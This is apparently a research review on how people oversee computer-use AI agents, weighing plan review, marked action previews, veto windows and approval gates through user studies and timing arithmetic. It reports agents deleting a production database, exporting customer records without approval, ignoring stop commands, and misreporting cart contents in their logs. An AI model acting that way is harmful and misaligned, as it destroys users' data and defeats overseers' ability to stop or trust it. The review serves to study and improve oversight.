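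The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues review existing research, much of it about people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervise it. That research is better evidence that relying on AI weakens skills than that overseeing it does. The skills also matter more in some tasks than in others. A developer who stops writing code may lose the ability to judge it, but a traveller booking a flight doesn't need much expertise to see that a box is ticked. The greater danger for the traveller is getting used to the agent being right and no longer looking.

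One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users evaluate results, while agent users have to authorise actions, often several steps into a running plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. Settling the question would require studying the same users over months.

They still recommend an explicit check before a single consequential action, and this check can offer alternatives instead of just a yes or no. For other work, they suggest that the agent finish a logical unit and then show all its changes together. They also suggest that people sometimes do the task without AI, take breaks, and record their own view before seeing the agent's.

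Another proposal is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. An interface with previews could do this by occasionally marking a wrong target that it will never click. If the user lets the error pass, they have probably stopped checking, and the agent could switch from a veto window to an approval gate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the results of these tests to monitor staff.

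### What a plan cannot show

Defenders of previews can accept much of this and still object that a plan is written before the agent has seen the pages it will act on. "Book it, adding no extras" doesn't show which button the agent will press or what it will type into a field. The user can approve a good plan, and the agent can then click "Continue" with the insurance box ticked, wrongly treating that as consistent with the plan. Similarly, in every altered task in *OSGuard*, the instruction was sound and the mistake came during execution.

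The user can't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its reasons roughly 10% of the time but still sounded very confident. A mark that the software draws after grounding doesn't depend on that account, because its position comes from the target the agent has chosen.

Automatic reviewers and final checks also leave gaps. A reviewer can miss what the agent missed, as happened in the *OSGuard* runs. A final check comes too late for anything the agent has already sent, a point Shi and DiFranzo make about confirmations that appear after a payment. At the checkout, reviewing the order summary would be too late to protect the phone number.

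This reply is strongest for wrong targets and wrong values. If the agent is about to click the 14th instead of the 15th, the user can see the mistake in the outline but not in the plan. The reply is weaker for the insurance, which the outline doesn't show either. A supporter of plan review could fairly say that the user is more likely to prevent that purchase by writing "no insurance" into the plan, provided the agent then checks for it.

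Magentic-UI combines these approaches. Besides the plan and the action guards, it animates the agent's actions in the browser to give users a live preview, and they can pause it at any time. Among the people who tested it, one asked for a two- or three-word explanation beside the cursor, and five wanted screenshots with the relevant page elements marked. Unlike a five-second preview, a marked screenshot is still there when the user comes back from another task.

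## Whether the viewer has time to stop the action

A marked screenshot waits for the user, but under a veto window the mark disappears when the agent clicks. Before then, the user has to notice that a mark has appeared, find it on the page, judge the action and press the stop control. The stop works only if

n + f + j + m + v + s < d,

where n, f, j and m are the times for noticing, finding, judging and pressing, v and s are the delays in the live view and the stop command, and d is the dwell time.

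Designers can shorten most of the steps between showing a preview and stopping the action. A chime helps a user who is looking at another window notice the preview sooner, an outline helps them find the target faster, and a single stop key makes stopping the action quicker. Designers can also start the timer only after the user's screen reports that it has drawn the preview, which roughly cancels the network delays in sending the preview to the user and the stop command back. If the connection drops before then, no report arrives and the action waits instead of running unseen.

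The time a user needs to judge a previewed action depends largely on what they have to check. A wrong date in a calendar can be spotted at a glance, but judging a click on "Continue" requires reading the order summary and the options above the button.

A pause control helps because the user can press it as soon as they have a doubt, then take their time reading the page. This works well for a click that looks odd, but less well for a click on "Continue", which looks right at first.

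### A booking of 20 steps

Suppose a booking takes 20 steps, of which 17 are routine and three matter: entering the phone number, clicking "Continue" and paying. The times below are invented and assume the user is looking at the live view when the mark appears.

| | Routine step | Step that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the mark | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Find the target | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Judge the action | 1.0 s | 6.0 s |
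| Press stop | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Delays in the live view and the stop command | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 3.5 s | 8.5 s |

The dwell time has to be longer than the total in the last row. Four ways of setting it give these results:

| Dwell time | Time added to the task | Can the user stop a routine step? | Can the user stop a step that matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s on every step | 100 s | Yes | No |
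| 9 s on every step | 180 s | Yes | Yes |
| 4 s on routine steps, 9 s on the other three | 95 s | Yes | Yes |
| 1 s on routine steps, 9 s on the other three | 44 s | No | Yes |

A five-second preview of every step gives the user enough time to check routine clicks but too little to check the important ones. Shortening each routine preview by one second and lengthening the important ones gives the user time to stop any step, and takes slightly less time overall. However, the software then has to identify the three important steps correctly. If it treats "Continue" as routine, the user gets four seconds to make a judgement that takes eight and a half.

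If every action has the same pause before it, each unnecessary step also adds to the delay. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) worked out the shortest sequence of actions for each of 369 desktop and browser tasks and found that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. If the booking needs 20 steps but the agent takes between 28 and 54, a five-second pause before each step adds between 2 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 30 seconds.

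The table applies to a user who is already looking at the live view. Someone who is doing something else and glances at it every 30 seconds still needs 8.5 seconds to stop the action, so they would have to glance within the first half-second of a nine-second mark. The chance of that is about 1 in 60. The mark would need a dwell time of 23.5 seconds to give this user an even chance, and by then it would probably be simpler for the agent to wait for the user's answer.

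### Where the time in a step goes

Agents are often slow enough that the viewer might already seem to have plenty of time to stop an action. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2, an open-source agent, on 37 tasks, using GPT-4.1 to plan and a smaller model for grounding. On one task, the agent used all 50 permitted steps and took more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds per step.

But nearly all of that time passes before the agent has a target. These are the average shares of task time for the four browser tasks:

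| Stage | Share of the time | What the software could show the user |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next step | 51.9% | Nothing definite, since the model has not settled on a step |
| Grounding | 3.5% | A description of the step |
| Carrying out the action | 1.7% | A mark on the target |
| Reflecting on the result | 36.0% | The page after the click |

If a 48-second step were divided in the same way, planning would take about 25 seconds, reflection 17, grounding less than two, and the action less than one. The user would look at an unchanging page for most of a minute, and then the agent would click almost as soon as it had found the button.

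Showing the model's reasoning as it appears would not help much either. Abhyankar and colleagues found that most of the planning and reflection time was spent processing the prompt, which includes the screenshots and notes from every earlier step, before the model wrote anything. The grounding model's output was always 12 tokens (words or fragments of words) and contained only coordinates. The software cannot mark a point on the screen until they arrive. Agents that use one model for both planning and grounding have the same limit, because the target is available only when the model returns the action.

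The wait also gets longer as the task goes on, because the prompt grows with each step. Later steps could take three times as long as the first ones. In a booking, payment comes near the end, so the longest waits would come just before the steps that matter most. By then the user may well have looked away, especially after a long stretch of correct clicks.

Giving the agent the page structure allows a more exact mark, but the added delay comes before the agent chooses an action, so it gives the viewer no extra time to stop that action. On the desktop programs that Abhyankar and colleagues tested, building the accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds.

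Those measurements are from 2025, and newer models may reason faster. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures the software around the model in two test environments for computer-use agents, OSWorld and Gym-Anything, and finds that most of their delay comes from a fixed two-second wait after every action. In Gym-Anything, a click involved about 2.1 seconds of fixed waiting and 0.15 seconds for the request that carried it out. The two-second wait doesn't give the viewer time to check or stop a click, because the last one has already happened and the model has not yet chosen the next.

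Agents will probably get faster, since developers have reason to shorten the waits and the reasoning. A five-second dwell makes each step of the 48-second agent about a tenth longer. For an agent that takes two seconds per step, the same dwell would more than triple the length of the task, and users would have a stronger reason to switch the dwell off.

Grouping actions can recover some of that time. Abhyankar and colleagues grouped actions that a person could carry out after a single look at the screen, such as clicking a text field, typing into it and pressing Enter. Browser tasks averaged 6.8 actions but 5.0 groups, and spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.6 actions but 5.9 groups. If a model returns a whole group at once, the software can show every target during a single dwell. At the checkout, the user could see the phone number together with the Enter keypress that submits it. Without a dwell,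 grouping leaves the viewer less time to stop the actions, because they run one after another with no reasoning in between.

The delay costs more when the website has a clock of its own. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks such as securing a ticket before a countdown ends. If the model observes the page at time t and takes Δt to choose an action, the action reaches the page at

t_act = t + Δt,

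and in the benchmark's wall-clock setting the page keeps changing during Δt. On a real site, a dwell would add to this, making it t + Δt + d. The benchmark also ends some tasks after a fixed period, such as five minutes. Twenty steps with five seconds each would use up a third of that before counting any reasoning, so an agent that pauses for the user's sake could lose the user's ticket.

### Failures that people saw too late

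Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems into 12 overlapping types. In one type, "no timely intervention", a person can see the failure but has no real opportunity to stop the action before it takes effect. Of the 60 incidents of this type, 54 involved a system working with high autonomy, meaning that it led the task while a person delegated, approved or watched.

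That is about 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1% of the 453 in which a person took part in every step. The difference is consistent with people losing the chance to intervene when they are not involved in each step. But the incidents come from two public databases built largely on press reports, and Wang and colleagues warn that the counts do not show how common each failure is. The corpus also includes systems very different from computer-use agents, such as a phone feature that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played.

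In one incident, a coding agent working on a routine task deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. A person who started watching at the first deletion would have had little hope of stopping the rest. A preview with a pause would have given a viewer time before the deletion, but only if someone was watching a routine task at that moment. In another incident, an agent exported 45,000 customer records because the export did not require approval. Requiring approval suits both cases better than a timed preview, since neither company would have lost much by waiting.

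Attempts to stop an agent can also fail. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start to delete the emails in her inbox and sent it several stop commands from her phone, with no effect. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program there, it had deleted more than 200 emails. She recognized the problem quickly enough, but s, the time for the stop to take effect, was too long because it included the trip to the computer. Showing the preview for longer is of little use if the stop control does not work from the device the person is holding.

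Research on automated cars measures takeover time, the interval between the car's request that the driver take control and the driver's first steering or braking. Takeover times are closer to the time someone needs to respond to an approval request than to the time they need to veto a click, so they are a poor basis for setting a preview's dwell. The car alerts the driver only when they have to take over, so the driver knows they must act, whereas a preview appears before every action and the user has to work out whether there is anything to object to. Drivers also have to regain a sense of the traffic and control a moving vehicle, while the agent's user only has to press a button.

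People may not respond even when they are prompted. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

### When people step in

The clearest evidence of how people use the time they get comes from a study of CowPilot, which gives users five seconds to veto an action. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use CowPilot for 20 tasks each and collected the 400 step-by-step records in a dataset called CowCorpus. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten themselves.

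| Average per task | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the set tasks | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Time in the set tasks | 93.1 s | 23.9 s |
| Steps in the participants' own tasks | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Time in the participants' own tasks | 71.7 s | 13.8 s |

(The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, which would be 3.7 per task and does not match these averages.)

Participants were in control for only about a fifth of the time in the set tasks and a sixth in the others, but these figures leave out the time they spent watching. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, they gave a neutral average rating of 4.05 on a seven-point scale. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the agent's delay at every step and the need to give users enough time to inspect each one. They did not time people doing the tasks alone, so the rating measures only participants' impressions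 of whether they saved time.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often each participant stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the task they did so, and whether they gave control back. A clustering program then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Group | What its members did |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Let the agent work from start to finish |
| Takeover | Stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves |
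| Hands-on | Stepped in often and took turns with the agent |
| Collaborative | Stepped in at selected points, fairly early, and gave control back |

The researchers set the number of groups to four, and with 20 people some of the groups must be very small, so another study might divide users differently. For pacing, the variation among users matters more than the exact groups. The researchers dropped the hands-off group from their later analysis because its members had not intervened at all, despite the five-second wait on each step. The records can't show whether these participants checked each action and agreed with it or stopped looking.

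Some people stepped in to correct a wrong click, or to help when the agent got stuck on a menu. Others found out what they wanted only by watching. For example, participants often didn't mention which brand of toothpaste they preferred until they saw the agent's choice. Judging such a choice probably takes longer than checking a marked date against the request, because the user has to form a preference before objecting. This is also a reason not to rely on the plan alone, since these users could not have written the preference into it.

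The participants were between 20 and 30 years old, already familiar with AI agents, and paid to do the tasks. More than half of the tasks they chose were searches for information, where a wrong click does little harm. The study is therefore a better guide to how people willing to use an agent divide the work with it than to how quickly an ordinary customer would stop a purchase.

### Equal pauses or a few long ones

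If people step in at only a few points, an agent might save time by pausing only there. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict at each step whether the user will intervene, from the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action.

The models' test set had 251 steps, and the user had intervened in 37 of them. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

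| Where the agent pauses | Pauses in 251 steps | Interventions it would have paused for, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 251 | 37 |
| Where Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and room to reason, predicts an intervention | 95 | 21 |
| Where Claude 4 Sonnet, without either, predicts one | 67 | 12 |
| Where the researchers' best model predicts one | 16 | 8 |
| No step | 0 | 0 |

The best model, a version of Gemma 27B trained on CowCorpus, paused rarely, and half of its pauses were at the right step, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Guo and colleagues emphasise that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the same models before training, but untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at most steps. After training, its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as a model would score by never predicting an intervention.

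The models learn from when people did intervene, which may differ from when they should have. If a participant overlooked a ticked insurance box, the step is recorded without an intervention, and the model learns that similar steps need no pause. Participants also had only five seconds to react, so the records probably contain too few interventions on the steps that take longest to judge. A model trained on these records could learn to move through those steps too quickly.

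Guo and colleagues then built the prediction into PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks the user only where the model expects an intervention. They invited all 20 participants back, and four took part. Across six questions about effort, control, preferences and speed, the four rated PlowPilot an average of 26.5% higher than they had rated CowPilot. Their average rating for time saved was 5.25, compared with 4.05 from the original 20, and they agreed that PlowPilot avoided interrupting them unnecessarily.

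The paper calls these results preliminary. All four participants used PlowPilot after 20 tasks' practice with CowPilot, and those who came back may have liked the agent more to begin with. The ratings suggest that people prefer fewer interruptions, but they don't measure how many mistakes users prevented or missed. An agent that skipped pauses the user needed would also feel less intrusive, at least until the user discovered a mistake.

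Uniform pacing limits how much can go wrong before somebody reacts, an advantage that the ratings could not measure. If an agent deleted emails one at a time with a five-second pause before each, 200 deletions would take nearly 17 minutes. A person who missed the first twenty previews could still save most of the emails. This limit disappears if the agent deletes them all with a single command, so a bulk action needs a long pause before it.

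A short pause on every step and a longer one on a few would keep some of this protection. In the invented booking, these pauses took 95 seconds in total, slightly less than pausing for five seconds on every step. A fixed list of actions, such as payments and deletions, could trigger the longer pauses, and a predictive model could add others. Because the model could only lengthen pauses, its 29 misses out of 37 would matter less than they would in an agent that relied on it to decide when to pause.

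Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, argue for a similar approach to coding agents. They distinguish speed, or output per unit of time, from pace, or how that speed is spread over time. An agent can work quickly and still pause before decisions that are hard to reverse. In their example, an agent chooses a software component and builds a large part of a program on it before the developer looks, so changing the choice means redoing that work.

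Their position paper on software development includes no experiment. It draws on a review of 20 sources, 12 of them from outside the academic literature, on why people slow down when they make software. Nearly all the sources assume that people write the code themselves, so they give reasons for taking time to think but no evidence on how long an agent's user needs to pause.

Reichel and colleagues point out that if an agent pauses as early as possible, the person may not yet have enough information to decide. If the agent pauses before opening the airline's site, the user has plenty of time but can't yet see the insurance box. At the "Continue" button, the user has the information but must decide before the dwell ends. The researchers plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before consequential decisions, and review after the work is finished, measuring how well developers identify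 and influence an agent's decisions under each.

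## Whether viewers recognise a wrong action when it is shown

Extra time helps only if the user can tell that the marked action is wrong. At the airline checkout, a user could study the outline around "Continue" for a minute and still let the click go ahead.

### Wrong targets and hidden consequences

Marking where the agent will click exposes a wrong target, such as the text beside the insurance box instead of the box itself. It doesn't reveal when clicking the right button will do something the user doesn't want because of a setting elsewhere on the page or what the airline does next. For example, the outline around "Continue" looks the same whether or not the insurance box is ticked.

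| Mistake at the checkout | What the mark shows | Where the user could find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent clicks the text beside the insurance box | An outline around the text | In the outline |
| The agent picks the 14th instead of the 15th | An outline around the 14th | In the outline, if they remember the date |
| The agent gives the airline a phone number it doesn't need | The field and the number | In the word "optional" beside the field |
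| The agent clicks "Continue" with the insurance box ticked | An outline around the right button | In the box or the total, elsewhere on the page |
| The agent clicks "Continue", and the airline starts sending marketing emails | An outline around the right button | Perhaps in the terms, perhaps nowhere |

The insurance purchase also starts with something the agent fails to do. It should have unticked the box, but leaving a box alone is not an action, so a preview has nothing to mark. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure on a mock website with a data-sharing box already ticked. Agents running on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the box and left it ticked. One agent's recorded reasoning was that the box was already ticked, "so I don't need to interact with that one". A viewer of either agent would have seen marks only on the ordinary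 steps around the box.

This difference affects how useful previews will be as agents improve. The earlier comparison of veto windows and approval gates used q for the chance that an attentive viewer recognises a mistake in time. That chance is really an average:

q = w × q_t + (1 − w) × q_h.

The share of mistakes that users catch in a preview depends on how many are wrong targets and how many are hidden consequences. Suppose, with invented figures, that users catch 90% of wrong targets and 30% of hidden consequences. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, users catch 60% of all mistakes. Better grounding would remove mostly wrong targets. The agent would then make fewer mistakes overall, but if only a tenth of those remaining were wrong targets, users would catch just 36% of them.

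### Preventing mistakes and stopping them

The experiment closest to this question is in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It had 48 people oversee agents in a live web environment and compared four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they engaged with it.

The researchers looked separately at how often the agent's problematic actions came up and how often people managed to correct them once they were visible. If a is the chance that a problematic action arises and c is the chance that the person stops it, the chance of harm is

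a × (1 − c).

The choice of strategy affected how often problematic actions arose more reliably than it affected how well people stopped them. Problematic actions arose less often with plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that did appear.

If a problematic action arises in 40% of tasks and people stop half of these actions, 20% of tasks end in harm. A better plan that halved the share of tasks with a problematic action would reduce the harm to 10%. Without a better plan, people would have to stop three-quarters of the problematic actions to get the same result. A next-action preview mainly affects the share of problematic actions that people stop, which proved harder to change.

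This supports putting oversight into the plan, but it doesn't show that controls during the run are useless, because a plan cannot stop an action that has got past it. Comparing c fairly between strategies is also difficult. A plan with the words "no extras" may prevent the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones. People who planned well would then face harder cases at run time and might seem worse at catching them.

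Participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust. The interviews are more useful for designers. Whether people stepped in depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, that a moment needed their judgement.

A preview that looks the same on every step does little to help viewers recognise a wrong action. In a thirty-step booking, the outline around "Continue" is the same shape and colour as the outlines around the name field and the date picker. Marking the important steps more strongly would help the user see which ones to read carefully, but the software is least likely to flag a step whose danger is hidden.

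### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A pre-ticked insurance box is a common example of a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people towards choices they might not otherwise make. Tang's team built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video, each containing one dark pattern. They tested six agents on the sites, then asked 22 people to do eight of the tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, the strongest of the six. The participants did not know the study was about manipulation.

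Participants oversaw Operator by watching a recording of it doing the task, with its written plan in one panel and its actions on the page in the other. They could pause the recording, let it play on, which the researchers counted as approval, or skip the task, which counted as disagreement. This rule was similar to a veto, since doing nothing let the agent carry on.

On four of the 16 sites, such as one with false time pressure and one that tried to shame the user, everybody avoided the trick with or without the agent. These are the five on which people working alone did worst:

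| Design | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Bad defaults, such as a box already ticked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Trick questions, such as a double negative beside a consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |

About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result changes a percentage by about nine points. The paper's text reports that 14 of 16 tasks improved under oversight, but its table shows that ten improved, four stayed at 100% and two got worse.

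Operator probably accounts for some of the improvement on ticked boxes. When the researchers first tested it without a supervisor, it avoided the trick on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five, which are the five in the table. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, the people overseeing it had little to do on the 11 sites, and higher figures there reflect the agent's behaviour more than their vigilance. The person's judgement mattered on the other five. Most people refused the ticked box and the trick question, but most went along with the registration and the hidden information.

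The study has no third condition in which Operator's choices stand without a supervisor, so it cannot separate the agent's contribution from the person's. It does offer some support for asking for confirmation, because participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly did so, for example before placing an order, and otherwise tended to accept what it did.

People who stepped in on their own usually did so because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They often then ended the task, which protected them from tricks they had not identified. They lost nothing by stopping, because the goods and accounts were fictional. Real customers would probably be slower to stop, since ending the task at the checkout would avoid the insurance but leave them without a flight.

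Overseeing the agent also made people slightly less likely to notice dark patterns. They said they had not noticed one 66% of the time when overseeing and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people look only at the path the agent has chosen. Four participants said they had paid attention only to the item it picked. Two others inspected only the tab it had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. One participant went back to the website and realised that the agent had chosen a smaller bag than they wanted.

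An outline might make this worse by drawing attention to the target when, at the checkout, the user needs to look up at the insurance box. The study didn't test outlines, so this is a guess, but a plausible one given how narrowly people looked without them.

Eight participants also described switching back and forth between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Some read only the plan, which would not mention a ticked box that the agent had missed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, such as whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest, and this left them less attention for reading the page.

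Tang's team recommend putting the explanation on the page itself, with highlights and simple controls to pause or undo, but they did not test this. One participant wanted the agent to highlight the important terms. At the checkout, that would mean marking the insurance box as well as "Continue", so the user would see both the click and the choice it would confirm. Again, the software would have to pick out the box first.

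### Signs that people go by

In Tang's study, one of the mock shops added an extra item to the cart, and 70% of the people working alone noticed and removed it. One agent noticed it too but checked out anyway. The extra item directly conflicted with the request, so people only had to compare the cart with what they had come to buy. The user with the flight ruled out extras from the start, so they could catch one the same way, but only if they look at the order before the agent moves on.

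When nothing contradicts the request so plainly, people seem to judge whether the agent's steps look sensible. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this repeatedly in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and knew something about agents.

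The first study appears to draw on the same sessions in which people ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and priced aquarium passes. Excluding runs that timed out or hit technical problems, the person and agent together got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium prices.

The aquarium errors were, in a sense, hidden consequences. In six runs the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none found the correct price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is, and so might not qualify for the residents' price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

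In the failed pizza order, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser had two. A preview containing only the agent's own description would have the same weakness.

In the second study, the researchers gave people finished runs and asked whether the answers were right. They tried three summaries of what the agent had done. People rejected 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a paragraph that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

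Magentic-UI users who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the process seemed reasonable. They did worst with the flowchart, the summary that showed the process most clearly. A preview also shows the process, one step at a time, and a viewer who watches an agent fill in the name, pick the date and click "Continue" sees a reasonable process throughout. Tang's participants, by contrast, stopped Operator because it behaved oddly.

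### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team put the checklist into a full interface. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to highlighted evidence in the agent's text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's usual record of steps. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and average ratings.

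| | Usual record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. With the new interface, they found the errors they caught about 40 seconds sooner, and they were more confident when they misjudged an answer.

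The samples are small. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in mistaken confidence only just excludes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also note that participants could use a browser freely and that many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences in accuracy. Nobody can do the task themselves in a five-second veto window.

The green ticks may explain part of the false confidence. The researchers made the annotations by hand from the agent's own record, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. They did this to imitate a system that builds its checklist from that record. A preview captioned "No extras added" would reassure viewers in the same way if the agent had overlooked the insurance.

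For previews, the time saved is valuable. The confidence is a problem, because a user who feels sure has no reason to press pause.

People in the second study praised the list of assumptions highly, and two of them used it to find errors. The list could have included "assumes the family does not live in Washington" for the aquarium, and it might include "leaves travel insurance as the site set it" for the flight. An outline cannot show this kind of information. But the new interface also listed assumptions, and people still caught no more wrong answers with it, so listing an assumption doesn't ensure that anyone questions it.

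### Checking without finding anything

Confidence is a poor guide in programming as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had an obvious defect in two, and had a silent defect in two. An obvious defect made the automatic checks fail with a comment that explained the problem. A silent defect broke one of the written requirements but passed all the checks.

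The silent defects resemble the ticked insurance box because the result looks right and every visible signal is good. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

Participants were also confident when they missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. Asking a user "Are you sure?" before a risky click would therefore reveal very little, since most people who were wrong would say yes.

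Nearly all of them did check something. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Number of tasks, out of 71 | Equivalent at the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 | Looks over the page |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | Looks for extras |
| Obtained evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | Compares the total with the fare |
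| Recognised the defect | 30 | Realises that the difference is insurance |
| Fixed it | 26 | Pauses the agent and unticks the box |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people checked the code in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. The supplied example did not expose the defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero, but people had to think of that test themselves.

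A preview does not help much at that stage. It shows the user that a click is coming and where it will land, but the user still has to think of checking for insurance. In five attempts, participants also produced evidence of the defect without understanding it, much as a user might see a total that is £18 too high and put it down to taxes.

Knowledge of Python helped people fix the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Someone who has booked many flights and knows that airlines add insurance may therefore supervise the booking better than someone who uses agents every day but rarely flies.

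Feedback may help too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second round, but more of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Part of the improvement could be practice, and one participant concluded from the feedback that the questions might contain a trap, a warning that a customer at a real checkout wouldn't get.

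Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds for previews, a user who catches the agent about to pick the wrong date will check the next mark or two closely, then relax after a few correct ones, and a booking may have a dozen correct steps between the calendar and "Continue".

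An interface cannot easily detect when a user is checking less carefully. The researchers recorded eye movements, heart and breathing measures, typing and cursor movement, but neither the eye movements nor the bodily signals reliably separated successful checking from unsuccessful. The clearest sign was that people who fixed a defect spent longer on the task and had their hands off the keyboard for 62% of it, compared with 43% for those who did not, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A design such as Operator's watch mode, which paused the agent when the user became inactive, could treat the most careful readers as absent.

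All of this evidence comes from people checking finished code, with as much time as they wanted and the means to run it. A viewer of a preview has a few seconds, no way to test the click and usually less interest in the details. But reading an order summary is much easier than finding a fault in a program. The programming results are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes people make than of how often an agent's users would make them.

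### How common the mistakes were

The experiments also showed people more mistakes than a working agent would normally make. Half of the answers in the Magentic-UI comparison were wrong, and four of the six programming tasks had defects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered study of how people supervise an AI assistant, 7 of the 18 actions each participant handled went beyond what the assistant should have done. People who find a mistake every few minutes have a reason to keep looking, as in the robot collision experiment.

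If an agent makes one mistake in several bookings, its user may see a hundred correct previews before the first wrong one. Caution was short-lived in the programming study, which is a reason to expect users to catch fewer wrong actions under those conditions. The catch rates in these experiments are therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to an average. People might do better with their own money at stake, but the purchases were fictional, so the experiments could not test this.

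False alarms also matter more when mistakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 30 actions is wrong, and that a viewer stops 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. In 300 actions, they would stop 6 of the 10 wrong ones and about 15 of the 290 correct ones. More than two-thirds of their interventions would be unnecessary, so a user could get tired of intervening even if they were fairly good at telling wrong actions from correct ones.

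### Isolating the mark

None of these experiments isolates the effect of marking an action in advance. Chen's team compared whole strategies, so a difference between two could come from the plan, the timing, the amount of control or the display. Tang's team compared working alone with watching a recording. The Magentic-UI and programming studies examined finished work, when it was too late to stop a click. The robot experiments come closest, because some compared the same movements with and without a display, but their participants judged only positions in space.

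A test of the mark would use the same agent runs for everyone and change only the preview. One group would see a plain live view. A second would see a mark on each target, followed by a pause before the agent acts. A third would get the same pause with no mark, because a pause alone gives people time to read the page, and its benefit could otherwise be mistaken for the mark's. A fourth could see the mark just after the click, to test whether it has to come first.

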